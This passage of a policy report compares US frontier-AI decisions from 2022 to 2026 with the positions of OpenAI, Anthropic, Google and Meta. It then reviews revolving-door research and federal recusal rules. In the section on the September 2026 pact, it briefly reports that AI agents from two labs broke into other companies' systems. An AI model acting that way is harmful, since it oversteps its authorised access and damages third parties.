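If a company changed its position, this section uses the company's latest statement from before the decision. It excludes later praise, since a company has reasons to welcome a rule it can't change. An asterisk marks a position known from press reports rather than the company's own statement.

| Decision | What it did | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
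|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls, Oct 2022 | Required licences to sell advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China | — | — | — | — |
| Voluntary commitments, July 2023 | Eight pledges on testing, security and public trust | Yes | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Executive Order 14110, Oct 2023 | Made developers of the largest models report on training and testing | Partly | Partly | — | — |
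| Diffusion rule, Jan 2025 | Extended chip licensing to most of the world | — | Partly | — | — |
| Repeal of Executive Order 14110, Jan 2025 | Ended the reporting duty | No | No | — | — |
| Withdrawal of diffusion rule, May 2025 | Ended the worldwide limits but kept those on China | Partly | No | Partly | — |
| Defeat of moratorium, July 2025 | Left states free to regulate AI | No | Yes | No | No* |
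| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Recommended faster building, open models, testing and chip controls | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Order on state laws, Dec 2025 | Directed lawsuits against state AI laws | Partly | No | Partly | Partly* |
| Order on access before release, June 2026 | Planned voluntary government access to models for up to 30 days | Yes* | Yes* | — | No* |
| Safety pact, Sept 2026 | Voluntary internal controls and independent audits | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |

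Of the 24 entries that compare a decision with a company's clear earlier position, four are full matches, twelve are partial and eight are mismatches. These totals depend on the scoring rules, and counting every signature as a match would raise the number of full matches from four to eleven. OpenAI and Anthropic have two full matches each, while Google and Meta have none. But OpenAI and Anthropic took clear positions more often, so they had more chances to match.

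Public requests are an imperfect guide to what a company wants. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington*, published in April 2026, suggested that AI companies can propose sweeping policies that they know are unlikely to be adopted, and later claim that they warned Washington. Some of the requests the table is based on may therefore be insincere. A company may also make its most important requests in private.

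### Chip exports

The Commerce Department issued its chip controls on October 7, 2022, almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They required a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100, or the tools to make them. None of the four companies had campaigned for the controls in public. Nvidia, which had the most to lose, had told investors in August that an earlier licensing demand put about $400 million of one quarter's sales at risk. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech that September that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. That national security aim explains the controls well enough without any influence from the labs.

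The diffusion rule went much further. The department announced it on January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office. It divided countries into three groups: close allies could buy chips fairly freely, most other countries could buy limited quantities, and China and other countries under arms embargoes remained shut out. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

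The companies disagreed about the rule. A week before the announcement, Amodei had called for stronger chip controls in a newspaper article with Matthew Pottinger, who had served in Trump's first White House. Anthropic later asked the Trump administration to keep the rule with some changes. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI proposed keeping the three groups but opening the most favoured one to more countries. Google complained in its own submission that the rule burdened American cloud companies too heavily, and Nvidia opposed the rule outright.

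The Trump administration withdrew the rule on May 13, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. Nvidia had wanted this, but it removed most of what Anthropic had asked to keep. The administration kept the controls on China but loosened them. In July 2025 it decided to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and Anthropic publicly objected. In December Trump said he would also allow sales of the more powerful H200. Anthropic was still asking for stricter export controls the following April, Axios reported.

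Chip exports are a poor example of policy following the labs. By the time of the H200 decision, Anthropic employed Chhabra, who had worked on these controls, yet policy still moved away from Anthropic's position. Hiring him may still have had some effect, since the controls might have been loosened further without him.

### The commitments and the order of 2023

Policy came closest to a lab's published request in the summer of 2023. OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023), submitted to a Commerce Department agency on June 12, supported registration and licensing for future generations of the most capable models. It also described a role for voluntary commitments on testing before release, tracing where content came from, and "trust and safety". Less than six weeks later, the White House announced commitments that covered all three areas. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection,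 Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed them, according to ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023).

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight pledges:

1. have internal and outside testers try to make models behave dangerously (red-teaming);
2. share information about risks with governments and other companies;
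3. protect unreleased model weights from theft;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. help users recognise AI-generated audio and images;
6. publish what models can and can't do;
7. research risks to society, such as bias;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Pledges about particular models covered only future models more powerful than any then on the market, so GPT-4 and Claude 2 were exempt.

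The timing doesn't show that OpenAI's comment led to the commitments. The White House had hosted the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google's parent company on May 4, so OpenAI may have been endorsing an idea it had already discussed with officials. A voluntary agreement will also nearly always look like a success for the companies, since it can contain only what they are willing to sign. It is more informative that they avoided any penalty for breaking a pledge. However, the White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended to keep to them until regulations on the same issues came into force.

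In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a powerful general-purpose model that might threaten national security (Federal Register, 2023). Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the training process and the model weights, and the results of their red-teaming. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data.

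Owners of large computing clusters had to report them too, if a cluster could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second and had fast enough internal connections. At that speed, a cluster would take 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, to reach the threshold for general models. Officials could therefore see from these reports who was able to train such a model, even if nobody had announced one.

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, so he did not need a new statute. The order did not require companies to get a licence, and a company that filed its reports could release its model whatever the tests had found.

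The order resembled OpenAI's request in two respects. OpenAI had suggested that developers disclose training runs likely to produce highly capable models, and had called the scale of computing a "promising basis" for deciding who should face extra duties. It did not get the licensing system it had asked for, but this is weak evidence that officials resisted the company, because a general licensing system would almost certainly have needed an act of Congress. Anthropic, replying to the same consultation, had asked for a way to report large training runs and for mandatory outside red-teaming, but got only the reporting. Google had opposed a new AI regulator and wanted NIST to guide existing agencies. The order gave NIST much of that role, but Google's comment didn't make clear whether it wanted a reporting duty.

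Shared belief plausibly explains these matches. Companies had to report on tests of whether their models could help make biological weapons, find software vulnerabilities, influence events or self-replicate. The July commitments had already covered three of these four subjects. Officials thus required part of what the companies had already promised, and may have expected little resistance for that reason. This agreement does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, because requiring the same reports may also have been in the public interest.

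The order does not fit Sacks's theory particularly well either. Its 10^26 reporting threshold put the main burden on the few companies able to pay for enormous training runs, while a startup with a smaller general-purpose model did not have to report. A licensing requirement would have been a much better barrier to new competitors, but OpenAI did not get one. The lower threshold for biological models could have applied to smaller developers, but these were not obvious rivals of ChatGPT.

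### State laws

The labs disagreed more openly about preemption, meaning federal rules that would override state AI laws, than about chip exports. OpenAI and Google both asked for preemption in their submissions of March 2025. OpenAI proposed that companies get protection from state laws in return for working voluntarily with the federal government. In May the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Anthropic opposed the moratorium, while the Financial Times reported in June that lobbyists for Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft were urging the Senate to keep it.

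The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, a heavy defeat for three of the four companies. Even if every lab had hired as many former executive branch officials as OpenAI, the result would probably have been the same. Anthropic was on the winning side, but its influence isn't a good explanation for a nearly unanimous vote. State officials of both parties had opposed the moratorium, and senators had their own reasons to protect their states' powers.

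Trump then pursued part of the same aim without Congress. His December 2025 executive order called for lawsuits and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with AI laws that the administration considered burdensome. This gave OpenAI and Google only part of what they had wanted, because an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and lawsuits may fail. By April 2026, attempts at preemption had "repeatedly failed," according to Axios, and a new White House proposal to Congress faced poor prospects. In June, Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was the main official continuing Sacks's work inside the White House, including the push for preemption, Axios reported.

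Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reported that OpenAI was by then seeking regulation at the state level, and that the White House had approved this strategy despite the December order. A company can prefer a single federal rule and still seek acceptable state rules while Congress fails to pass one. But if Semafor's anonymous sources are right, the administration was more tolerant of state regulation when OpenAI asked for it.

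### The AI Action Plan

Trump's order of January 23, 2025 (reproduced by Counsel Stack) revoked policies that "act as barriers to American AI innovation" and gave officials 180 days to write an action plan. The July plan drew on more than 10,000 public comments, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026).

The White House's AI Action Plan included something that each of the four companies, Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, wanted. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* describes how the first part of the plan sought to remove regulatory barriers and promote open models. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had publicly argued for open models a year earlier. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all asked for help with energy and data centres, and the plan recommended faster permits for building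 them. Anthropic had asked for government testing of national security risks, and the plan gave the government's testing centre the lead in evaluating frontier models for chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber threats. The plan also recommended stricter enforcement of export controls on chips.

These matches are weaker evidence of company influence than they look. A plan with more than 90 recommended actions, written after 10,000 comments, will contain something that almost any large commenter asked for. The January order had also already made American dominance in AI official policy, so companies had reason to present their requests as ways to achieve it. OpenAI asked for licensing in 2023 but emphasised protection from state laws in 2025, and the election may have affected the company's requests as much as those requests affected policy.

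A request made by only one company would be a better test of a company's influence, but Anthropic was not alone in seeking government testing. In 2024 the House Science Committee had passed a bill for a similar testing centre, and a House task force with leaders from both parties had made 89 recommendations, many of which also appeared in the plan. The plan also recommended that research institutions with federal funding screen orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a dangerous virus. Biden's 2023 order, as published in the Federal Register, had already linked research funding to such screening. The two administrations had very different views of regulation, so shared expert opinion is a more likely reason for their similar recommendations than one company's persuasion.

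The plan also left out some of what the companies requested. Anthropic wanted a federal requirement that developers disclose their safety practices. OpenAI and Google had asked for firm legal protection for training models on copyrighted material.

### The order that Trump postponed

A leaked draft of the June 2, 2026 order lets us compare the text before and after part of the industry objected. That comparison is better evidence of influence than any of the earlier matches between company requests and federal policy.

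Officials were considering the order after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model with such strong hacking abilities that the company limited its release, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). Most of the draft dealt with the government's own defences. The disputed part asked agencies to design a voluntary system through which developers could give officials up to 90 days of early access to models with advanced cyber abilities. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, describe this as about the mildest intervention the government could have drafted. They also acknowledge its drawbacks, since a company that took part might release its model later than one that didn't.

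The White House invited leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony on May 21. The companies had reportedly received a draft two days earlier (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying in. Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, had telephoned Trump that morning. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, the head of xAI, had also spoken with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk denied influencing the decision, writing on X that the president spoke to him only after declining to sign (*Trump AI regulation postponed*).

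The labs disagreed about the order. Fortune reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they favoured the voluntary system, while Semafor named Musk and Zuckerberg among those who persuaded the White House to stop it. One of Axios' sources gave a simpler explanation: Trump "just hates regulation". Both explanations could be true, because opponents of the order may have needed only to describe it as regulation to a president already inclined to refuse.

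Twelve days later Trump signed a revised version. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, found two notable changes. The maximum period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, although some in the industry had wanted 14, and the Secretary of Commerce was added to the consultations. The rest was largely the same. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director who had been counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks may have won the battle over delay but had "lost the war".

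The last-minute opposition therefore seems to have delayed the policy by less than two weeks and reduced access by 60 days. This effect is fairly well documented, but the people credited with it were Sacks and two chief executives, none of whom needed a former Biden official to reach the president. OpenAI and Anthropic, the labs with the most former Biden officials, had supported the draft.

The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives the director of the National Security Agency the final decision on which models qualify. It also rules out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence. According to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, the White House denied on social media that it was overseeing AI models, saying that such oversight would have "chilling effects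 on free speech and innovation".

PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) overstates how closely the new system mirrors the requirement Trump had revoked. Biden's order required companies to submit information and test results but gave officials no set period with a model before its release. Trump's order asks for access to the model itself, which is more intrusive, but companies can refuse. PPC Land also says the 30 days fall before public release, but the order's text puts them before release to "other trusted partners", the selected organisations that get a model early, so the public may have to wait longer.

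Here too, shared belief may explain some of the match with OpenAI's position. Frazier and Rozenshtein note that the draft resembled a "kick the tires" period that Frazier and Dean Ball had publicly proposed. If the proposal influenced the order, it did so while Ball worked for neither the government nor a lab.

The order's effects are harder to judge. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that by early August the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, and lawmakers were criticising its approach as "ad-hoc". Because the administration does not plan to publish the terms of the review system agreed that month, outsiders can't compare them with what each company wanted.

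### The pact of September 2026

On September 29, after a lunch at the White House, Trump and the companies released a voluntary agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They agreed to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, and to have a board committee review reports on these controls. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), they also promised to work with "independent auditors" and to prevent their systems from hacking into others'.

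Trump called the pact "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it. In November the administration still hadn't said how it would monitor the companies, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The pact suited any company that wanted to avoid binding rules, but it fell short of what some signatories had asked for. Amodei had been the most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, but none of the reported terms would slow it. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the federal testing centre more money and support, and the pact didn't promise that either.

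The government had other reasons to act. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, and congressional elections were five weeks away. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll cited by The Straits Times, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55 percent thought slowing development would be good. This pressure explains why Trump wanted an agreement, but not why he accepted one without penalties. His own dislike of regulation and the companies' preferences are both possible reasons.

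The pact's content is close to that of Biden's 2023 commitments, with outside testing in one and independent audits in the other. But Biden's White House described its commitments as preparation for new laws, while Trump continued to oppose federal legislation, as Duball notes. Zuckerberg said at the White House that the pact was "a start". More may follow. In *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, DiMolfetta (2026) wrote in October that a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, had 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI.

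### The election and the reversals of 2025

All eight mismatches in the table date from Trump's second term, but this is weak evidence that the labs had more influence under Biden. Only four clear positions from the Biden years can be compared, of which one was a full match and three were partial matches. The labs also disagreed more openly after 2025, so almost any decision was bound to disappoint at least one of them. Three of the eight mismatches come from a single Senate vote.

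The 2024 election explains the repeal of Executive Order 14110 much better than anyone's career does. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, little more than a month after Biden signed the order, Trump promised to cancel it. The Republican platform of July 2024 repeated the promise, and Trump kept it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Kelly, Buchanan and Chhabra were still working for Biden when Trump made the promise, and Trump did not name Sacks as his AI adviser until December 2024. Investors who disliked the order may have influenced the campaign, but they did not need to hire anyone from the government to do so.

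The repeal of Biden's 2023 order also ended a duty that OpenAI and Anthropic had, in part, asked for. If Biden's officials had written the order to please a future employer, the benefit would have lasted less than 15 months. This doesn't rule out such a motive, because the officials could not know in 2023 who would win the election. The companies later hired these officials, but that did not preserve the order.

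The election explains less of the other reversals. Trump made no comparably clear campaign promise about the diffusion rule, which was a week old when he took office. Republicans were also not united on chips, as Pottinger's article with Amodei shows. The Republican victory did not produce preemption either, since nearly every Republican senator voted against the moratorium. By May 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, reportedly wanted the order on frontier models signed, and more than 60 figures from Trump's movement had called for mandatory testing, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein. Mythos and the hacking incidents seem to have pushed the administration back towards the kind of oversight it had rejected a year earlier.

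Officials' career prospects could still have affected details that no campaign discussed but that a future employer might care about a great deal, such as the 10^26 threshold, the list of dangers to test for, or the decision to rely on companies' own red-teaming.

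## Whether officials favoured companies that might hire them

An official who will soon need a new job might settle policy details in the way a likely employer would prefer, even if the employer never asks. This is the main way that Biden officials' later jobs at AI labs could have affected the policy they made in office. Economists have looked for such favouritism among patent examiners, government lawyers and bank regulators, with mixed results.

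### How a job prospect could change a decision

Suppose an official is deciding how lenient to be towards a company. Leniency may raise the chance of a job offer, but it also raises the chance that someone will notice the favour. The official's expected gain is:

*p* × *G* − *q* × *C*

Here *p* is the chance of an offer, and *G* is how much more the job is worth than the official's next best option. The chance of exposure is *q*, and *C* is the official's loss from exposure, through damage to reputation, lost work or legal penalties. The table uses invented figures, with *G* at $500,000 and *C* at $1 million.

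| Conduct | Chance of offer | Expected gain from job | Chance of exposure | Expected cost of exposure | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10% | $50,000 | 0% | $0 | $50,000 |
| Slightly lenient | 15% | $75,000 | 1% | $10,000 | $65,000 |
| Very lenient | 17% | $85,000 | 5% | $50,000 | $35,000 |

A purely selfish official would choose slight leniency, which is worth $15,000 more than strictness. Blatant favours are worth less than slight leniency because the risk grows faster than the chance of an offer. With figures like these, we should expect small favours in decisions that could reasonably have gone either way, which are the hardest for outsiders to detect. Anyone who values doing the job properly at more than $15,000 would stay strict, as many officials would.

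Leniency towards a company helps an official get a job there only if it raises the chance of an offer. Few people can test advanced AI models, so a skilled tester may get offers from several labs regardless of any decision made in office. But a lab about to sell shares to the public may be able to offer far more than $500,000, and then even a small rise in the chance of an offer is worth a lot.

The calculation reverses if companies want skill more than favours. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, describe this rival account, from earlier work by the economists Che and Salant, in which officials may enforce rules more aggressively because doing so builds their expertise and shows it to future employers. Suppose strict work brings a 15 percent chance of an offer and slight leniency only 10 percent, with the other figures unchanged.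 Strictness is then worth $75,000 to the official and slight leniency $40,000, so the prospect of a job makes the official stricter.

The right account depends on why companies hire former officials. A company that wants someone to influence former colleagues will value a record of being friendly to companies, while one that wants technical or legal knowledge will value a record of competent work. Labs plausibly want both, and the balance probably differs between a former model tester and a former White House adviser.

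Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, add a possibility they call "regulatory schooling", in which officials favour complicated rules because companies will later pay for people who understand them. The leniency model fits the Revolving Door Project's complaint about lax rules. Regulatory schooling is a better fit for Sacks's complaint about excessive regulation, since an official could gain from new rules that no lab had asked for.

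### Patent examiners

The best evidence of favouritism comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) links about one million decisions on patent applications between 2001 and 2015 to the examiners' later jobs. Nearly all the examiners who moved to private practice joined law firms, which file applications for inventors. These examiners' approval rate was 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points (12.6 to 17.6 percent) higher for applications from the firm that later hired them than for those from other firms. The office approved 63 percent of applications overall.

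These examiners had the freedom and the motive to be lenient. A supervisor had to review each decision, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this review as mostly a "rubber stamp". They put an examiner's pay after two years at roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while an examiner with a law degree could start at a firm on as much as $160,000.

A link between approvals and later jobs is not enough to show favouritism, as the study's own model makes clear. It describes each decision as:

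*y* = *θx* + *η* + *ε*

Here *y* is how much patent protection the examiner grants, and *x* is how much the examiner wants to work for the firm. The other two terms together are how much protection the examiner thinks the firm deserves, and *η* is the part that may be related to wanting the job. Favouritism means that *θ* is greater than zero. But an examiner who thinks highly of a firm may both approve its applications and want to work there, in which case approvals and jobs would be correlated even if *θ* were zero.

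The office sends each application to a unit that specializes in the technology, and the unit assigns applications to its examiners more or less at random. Otherwise, an examiner could pick out a favourite firm's strongest applications and properly approve them. Under random assignment, a firm's applications should be about equally strong whether they reach an examiner who will later join the firm or a colleague who won't. If the future employee approves more of them, the quality of the applications is unlikely to be the reason.

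But random allocation doesn't determine who takes which job, so Tabakovic and Wollmann needed other tests to account for examiners' tastes. They compared each examiner's treatment of the future employer with the same examiner's treatment of other firms, which removes the effect of an examiner being generous to everyone. They also found that the extra approvals for future employers averaged 16 percentage points in years when private employers were adding many jobs, compared with 7.4 points in weak years. This pattern fits the hope of a job better than personal liking for a firm, which has no obvious reason to follow the business cycle.

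Another test was based on where the examiners had gone to college. People often look for work near their old college, and examiners who later left for law firms were more lenient toward firms near the college they had attended. Examiners who stayed at the office showed no such pattern, so loyalty to a region can't explain the leniency. Departing examiners were also more lenient toward firms that might have hired them but didn't. Firms in the same ZIP code as the eventual employer had approval rates 6.2 to 11 percent higher.

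The favoured patents seem to have been worse. Later patents cited them 21 to 27 percent less often than other patents, as one would expect if examiners had lowered their standards. Yet the examiners who left did good work otherwise, and the patents they granted drew roughly 6 to 9 percent more citations than their colleagues' patents. Tabakovic and Wollmann don't think secret deals are needed to explain the results, since examiners may just avoid annoying people they will soon ask for a job.

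### Lawyers, bank regulators and credit analysts

Studies of other regulators give more support to the rival account. deHaan and colleagues followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the laws on company accounts and share trading. The lawyers worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007, and 31 percent later joined private law firms. The study measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings ran alongside the case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive personally.

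SEC lawyers who later joined firms that specialize in defending clients against the agency had been tougher on all three measures. Compared with the cases of lawyers who joined a mid-ranked firm, the cases of those who joined a firm at the 75th percentile of specialization had 28 percent higher damages, and were 6.8 percent more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4 percent more likely to include charges against the chief executive. These lawyers may have been more able, although the study controlled for their education and experience. It also found some signs of favouritism. Future employees of specialist firms were less tough on some measures if they worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or if their new firm employed many former SEC staff.

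The study covers only cases the SEC filed, so it would miss a lawyer who did a future employer's client the larger favour of not suing at all. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, raised this problem in The New York Times, saying the group had found contacts between current and former staff "long before an investigation got to the litigation stage". deHaan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not study what happens before a case is filed, and that their results don't cover senior leaders or the writing of rules. These gaps seriously limit how well the study applies to AI policy, which consists mostly of senior officials deciding what to require. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) judged the research on whether departures weaken the SEC to be inconclusive.

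Lucca and colleagues studied bank regulators on a larger scale but in less detail. They collected about 34,000 online career histories and compared departures with the number of severe enforcement actions in each state and year. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was strict, whereas fewer should have left if they generally traded leniency for jobs. This counts against widespread favouritism, but banks facing strict enforcement may also need more people who understand regulators, which would raise departures even if some individuals had gone easy on their future employers. Lucca and colleagues call this evidence "admittedly naïve to some extent".

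Credit analysts, like government officials, judge companies that may later hire them. Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, examined 24,406 ratings by 245 analysts at Moody's, a credit rating agency, between 2000 and 2009. She measured accuracy by how much a separate Moody's team later corrected each rating. An analyst whose accuracy was one standard deviation above average was 5.5 percentage points more likely to join a prestigious investment bank. When the chance of such a job rose by one standard deviation, accuracy improved by 38 to 44 percent, so the prospect seems to have made analysts work harder.

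But Kempf also found that optimism about one bank's deals made an analyst more likely to join that bank. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, found that analysts gave inflated ratings to their future employers before they moved, but not to other companies they rated. A person can therefore do better work overall because of outside job prospects and still favour one employer. This may be why studies of average conduct, such as the bank study, look more reassuring than those that match each official with a particular future employer.

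Findings also vary by agency, according to a research review on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025). Cohen's 1986 study of members of the Federal Communications Commission is the older study closest to AI policy. According to Lucca and colleagues, it found that commissioners who later worked in the industry voted more in its favour during their last year in office. Commissioners set policy, as White House advisers do, but their votes are public, while most decisions about AI leave no such record.

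### Why AI policy offers no similar test

The patent study covered a million decisions, each made mostly by one person about one firm. Federal officials made only about a dozen major decisions on frontier AI between 2022 and 2026, and most of these affected several labs at once. Many people also worked on each decision. Even if an order favoured a lab that later hired one of the order's drafters, the order alone wouldn't show that the drafter was responsible for the favourable terms.

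Nobody assigned officials to AI policy at random either, so convictions an official held before taking the post could explain both the policy and the later job. This is the problem of *η* in the patent study's equation. There is no randomly chosen comparison group of otherwise similar officials who handled the same decisions.

The federal testing centre's tests of individual models are the closest equivalent to patent examinations. If the centre assigned its testers to models in rotation and released the records, a researcher could check whether testers who later joined a lab had judged its models more leniently. There would still be far fewer tests than patent examinations, so only a large difference would be detectable.

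### What officials must do while looking for work

Federal law lets officials look for a job at a company their work affects, but it may require them to stop doing that work. A criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, bars an official from participating personally and substantially in a "particular matter" in which a company has a financial interest, if the official knows of that interest and is negotiating with the company for a job or has already arranged one. The law covers recommendations and advice as well as decisions, so a White House adviser can't avoid it by leaving the final signature to someone else.

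Ethics regulations require officials to step aside from matters affecting a prospective employer (recusal) even before job negotiations begin. The duty starts when an official is "seeking employment", which includes sending a company an unsolicited message about a possible job or answering the company's approach with anything other than a rejection. An official who sends a résumé and hears nothing stops "seeking employment" after two months. In some cases, the agency may give an official written permission to keep working on the matter.

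Two of the regulation's examples show how much depends on what officials say. In one, an official tells a state agency that he or she can't discuss a job while working on a project that affects it, but would like to do so afterwards. The official has begun seeking employment, because postponing the discussion isn't a refusal. In the other, a political appointee gets a call from a law firm three months before the administration ends and answers, "I am not talking to anyone about employment until I leave the Government." That counts as a rejection, so the appointee has no duty to step aside, despite now knowing that the firm is interested. The appointee may still hope to hear from the firm again, and such a hope was enough for the favouritism in the patent study.

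The STOCK Act of 2012 also requires officials senior enough to have to file public financial disclosures to report job negotiations. They must notify an agency ethics official in writing within three business days of starting negotiations, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations. They must name the employer and the date, and file a recusal notice if there is a conflict of interest or the appearance of one. Most other employees file nothing when they start looking for a job, according to ethics guidance published by AFSA (2024), the American diplomats' association.

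How much Section 208 restrains someone working on AI depends on the kind of policy. The Office of Government Ethics' *The Nettlesome Question of Particular Matters of General Applicability* (2014) distinguishes three kinds of matter: broad matters, such as general health care reform; particular matters that affect a defined group, such as an industry; and particular matters that involve specific parties, such as a government contract. Section 208 covers only the last two. A rule on exporting portable computers is of the second kind because it affects a defined industry.

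The table sorts some of the main AI measures into these categories. The classifications are inferences from the guidance, and an agency's ethics lawyers could disagree with them.

| AI measure | Probable category | Would an official in job talks with a lab have to step aside? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan | Broad matter | Probably not |
| Executive Order 14110 as a whole | Broad matter | Probably not |
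| Detailed reporting rule for developers of large models | Defined group | Yes, if it directly and predictably affected the lab's finances |
| Diffusion rule on chips and model weights | Defined group | Yes, on the same condition |
| Testing agreement with the lab | Specific parties | Yes, on the same condition |

A reporting rule based on the 10^26 threshold probably wouldn't count as a matter with specific parties, even though few companies could have trained a model large enough to reach it. The guidance places a rule on one type of medical device in the middle category even if only three or four companies make it, because others could enter the market. Under the guidance, officials also generally needn't break a broad matter into smaller parts that might count as particular matters. An adviser who drafted the reporting section of Executive Order 14110 while discussing a job with a lab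 might therefore have broken no rule, although the guidance tells officials to consider whether the public would see a conflict.

The law is therefore strictest about dealings with a single company and has the least effect on general policy, where a small change in wording can matter to every lab. Even a testing agreement with one company might fall outside section 208 if it had no direct effect on the company's finances, for example because it was voluntary and involved no payment.

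### The public record on AI officials

A good case that an official favoured a future employer would need three kinds of evidence:

1. a dated record showing that the official and the company had discussed a job, or that the official was hoping for one, before the decision;
2. proof that the official worked on the decision and did not step aside;
3. a sign that the official treated the company better than its rivals, or better than before the job became a possibility.

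An official's failure to recuse themselves would be important evidence of a breach, but the company could still have received the treatment it deserved. Unequal treatment could also be justified, for example if one lab had a more dangerous model. There is no public evidence of all three kinds for any official who made AI safety policy and later joined a lab.

Kelly joined Anthropic in March 2025, according to The Daily Beast, a few weeks after leaving the testing centre. They could have begun talks before she left, but a few weeks is also long enough for Anthropic to have hired her after she became available. Talks in February would not show whether the prospect of a job influenced the centre's agreement with Anthropic the previous August. If she had been discussing a job with Anthropic while the centre negotiated that agreement, she would probably have had to step aside from the negotiations.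 There is no public sign that she was discussing one then.

Kelly's agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, doesn't rule out leniency towards labs in general. The patent examiners were generous to other firms that might have hired them, while the credit analysts inflated ratings only for the employer they joined. Kelly also had options outside AI. Her biography in Fortune (2025) says she had been a senior vice president at the financial company Capital One Investing. In the model above, a good alternative makes a lab's offer less valuable to an official, and so reduces the temptation to favour labs to get one.

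After the election of November 2024, Biden's political appointees knew that they would almost certainly need new jobs in January, so the timing of his policies is a rough guide to where favouritism was most likely. The diffusion rule, which was partly what Anthropic wanted, came after the election, while Executive Order 14110, the testing agreements and the national security memorandum all came before it. An official in job talks with Anthropic would probably have had to stop working on the rule, since it restricted exports of model weights. No public document shows that any official was in that position.

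The public dates are just as incomplete for the Trump officials. News of Lind's planned departure came in June 2026, the same month as the order on early access to models. OpenAI, his next employer, reportedly supported the order. Public reports don't describe what part he played in it, if any, or when he first discussed a job with the company. Mythos had also given officials a strong reason of their own to want the order.

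Christiano is the exception, because the OpenAI Foundation announced his recusals along with his appointment. Under the ethics regulations, even unpaid board service counts as employment, so any duty to step aside would have begun when he and OpenAI started discussing the seat. The date of that first discussion isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether he worked on any evaluations after it.

The STOCK Act notices could settle some of these questions, since they record when negotiations began and with whom. But officials send them to their agency's ethics office, and the regulation doesn't require the agency to publish them. A freedom of information request might produce some, although agencies can withhold personal information. The Washington Examiner used records from such a request for its April 2026 article on hiring in Biden's White House, about four years after the events. Until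 someone obtains the notices for the AI officials, we can infer little from the lack of a public recusal, because outsiders might not be able to distinguish an official who properly stepped aside from one who should have but didn't.

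## Whether former officials won better treatment for their new employers

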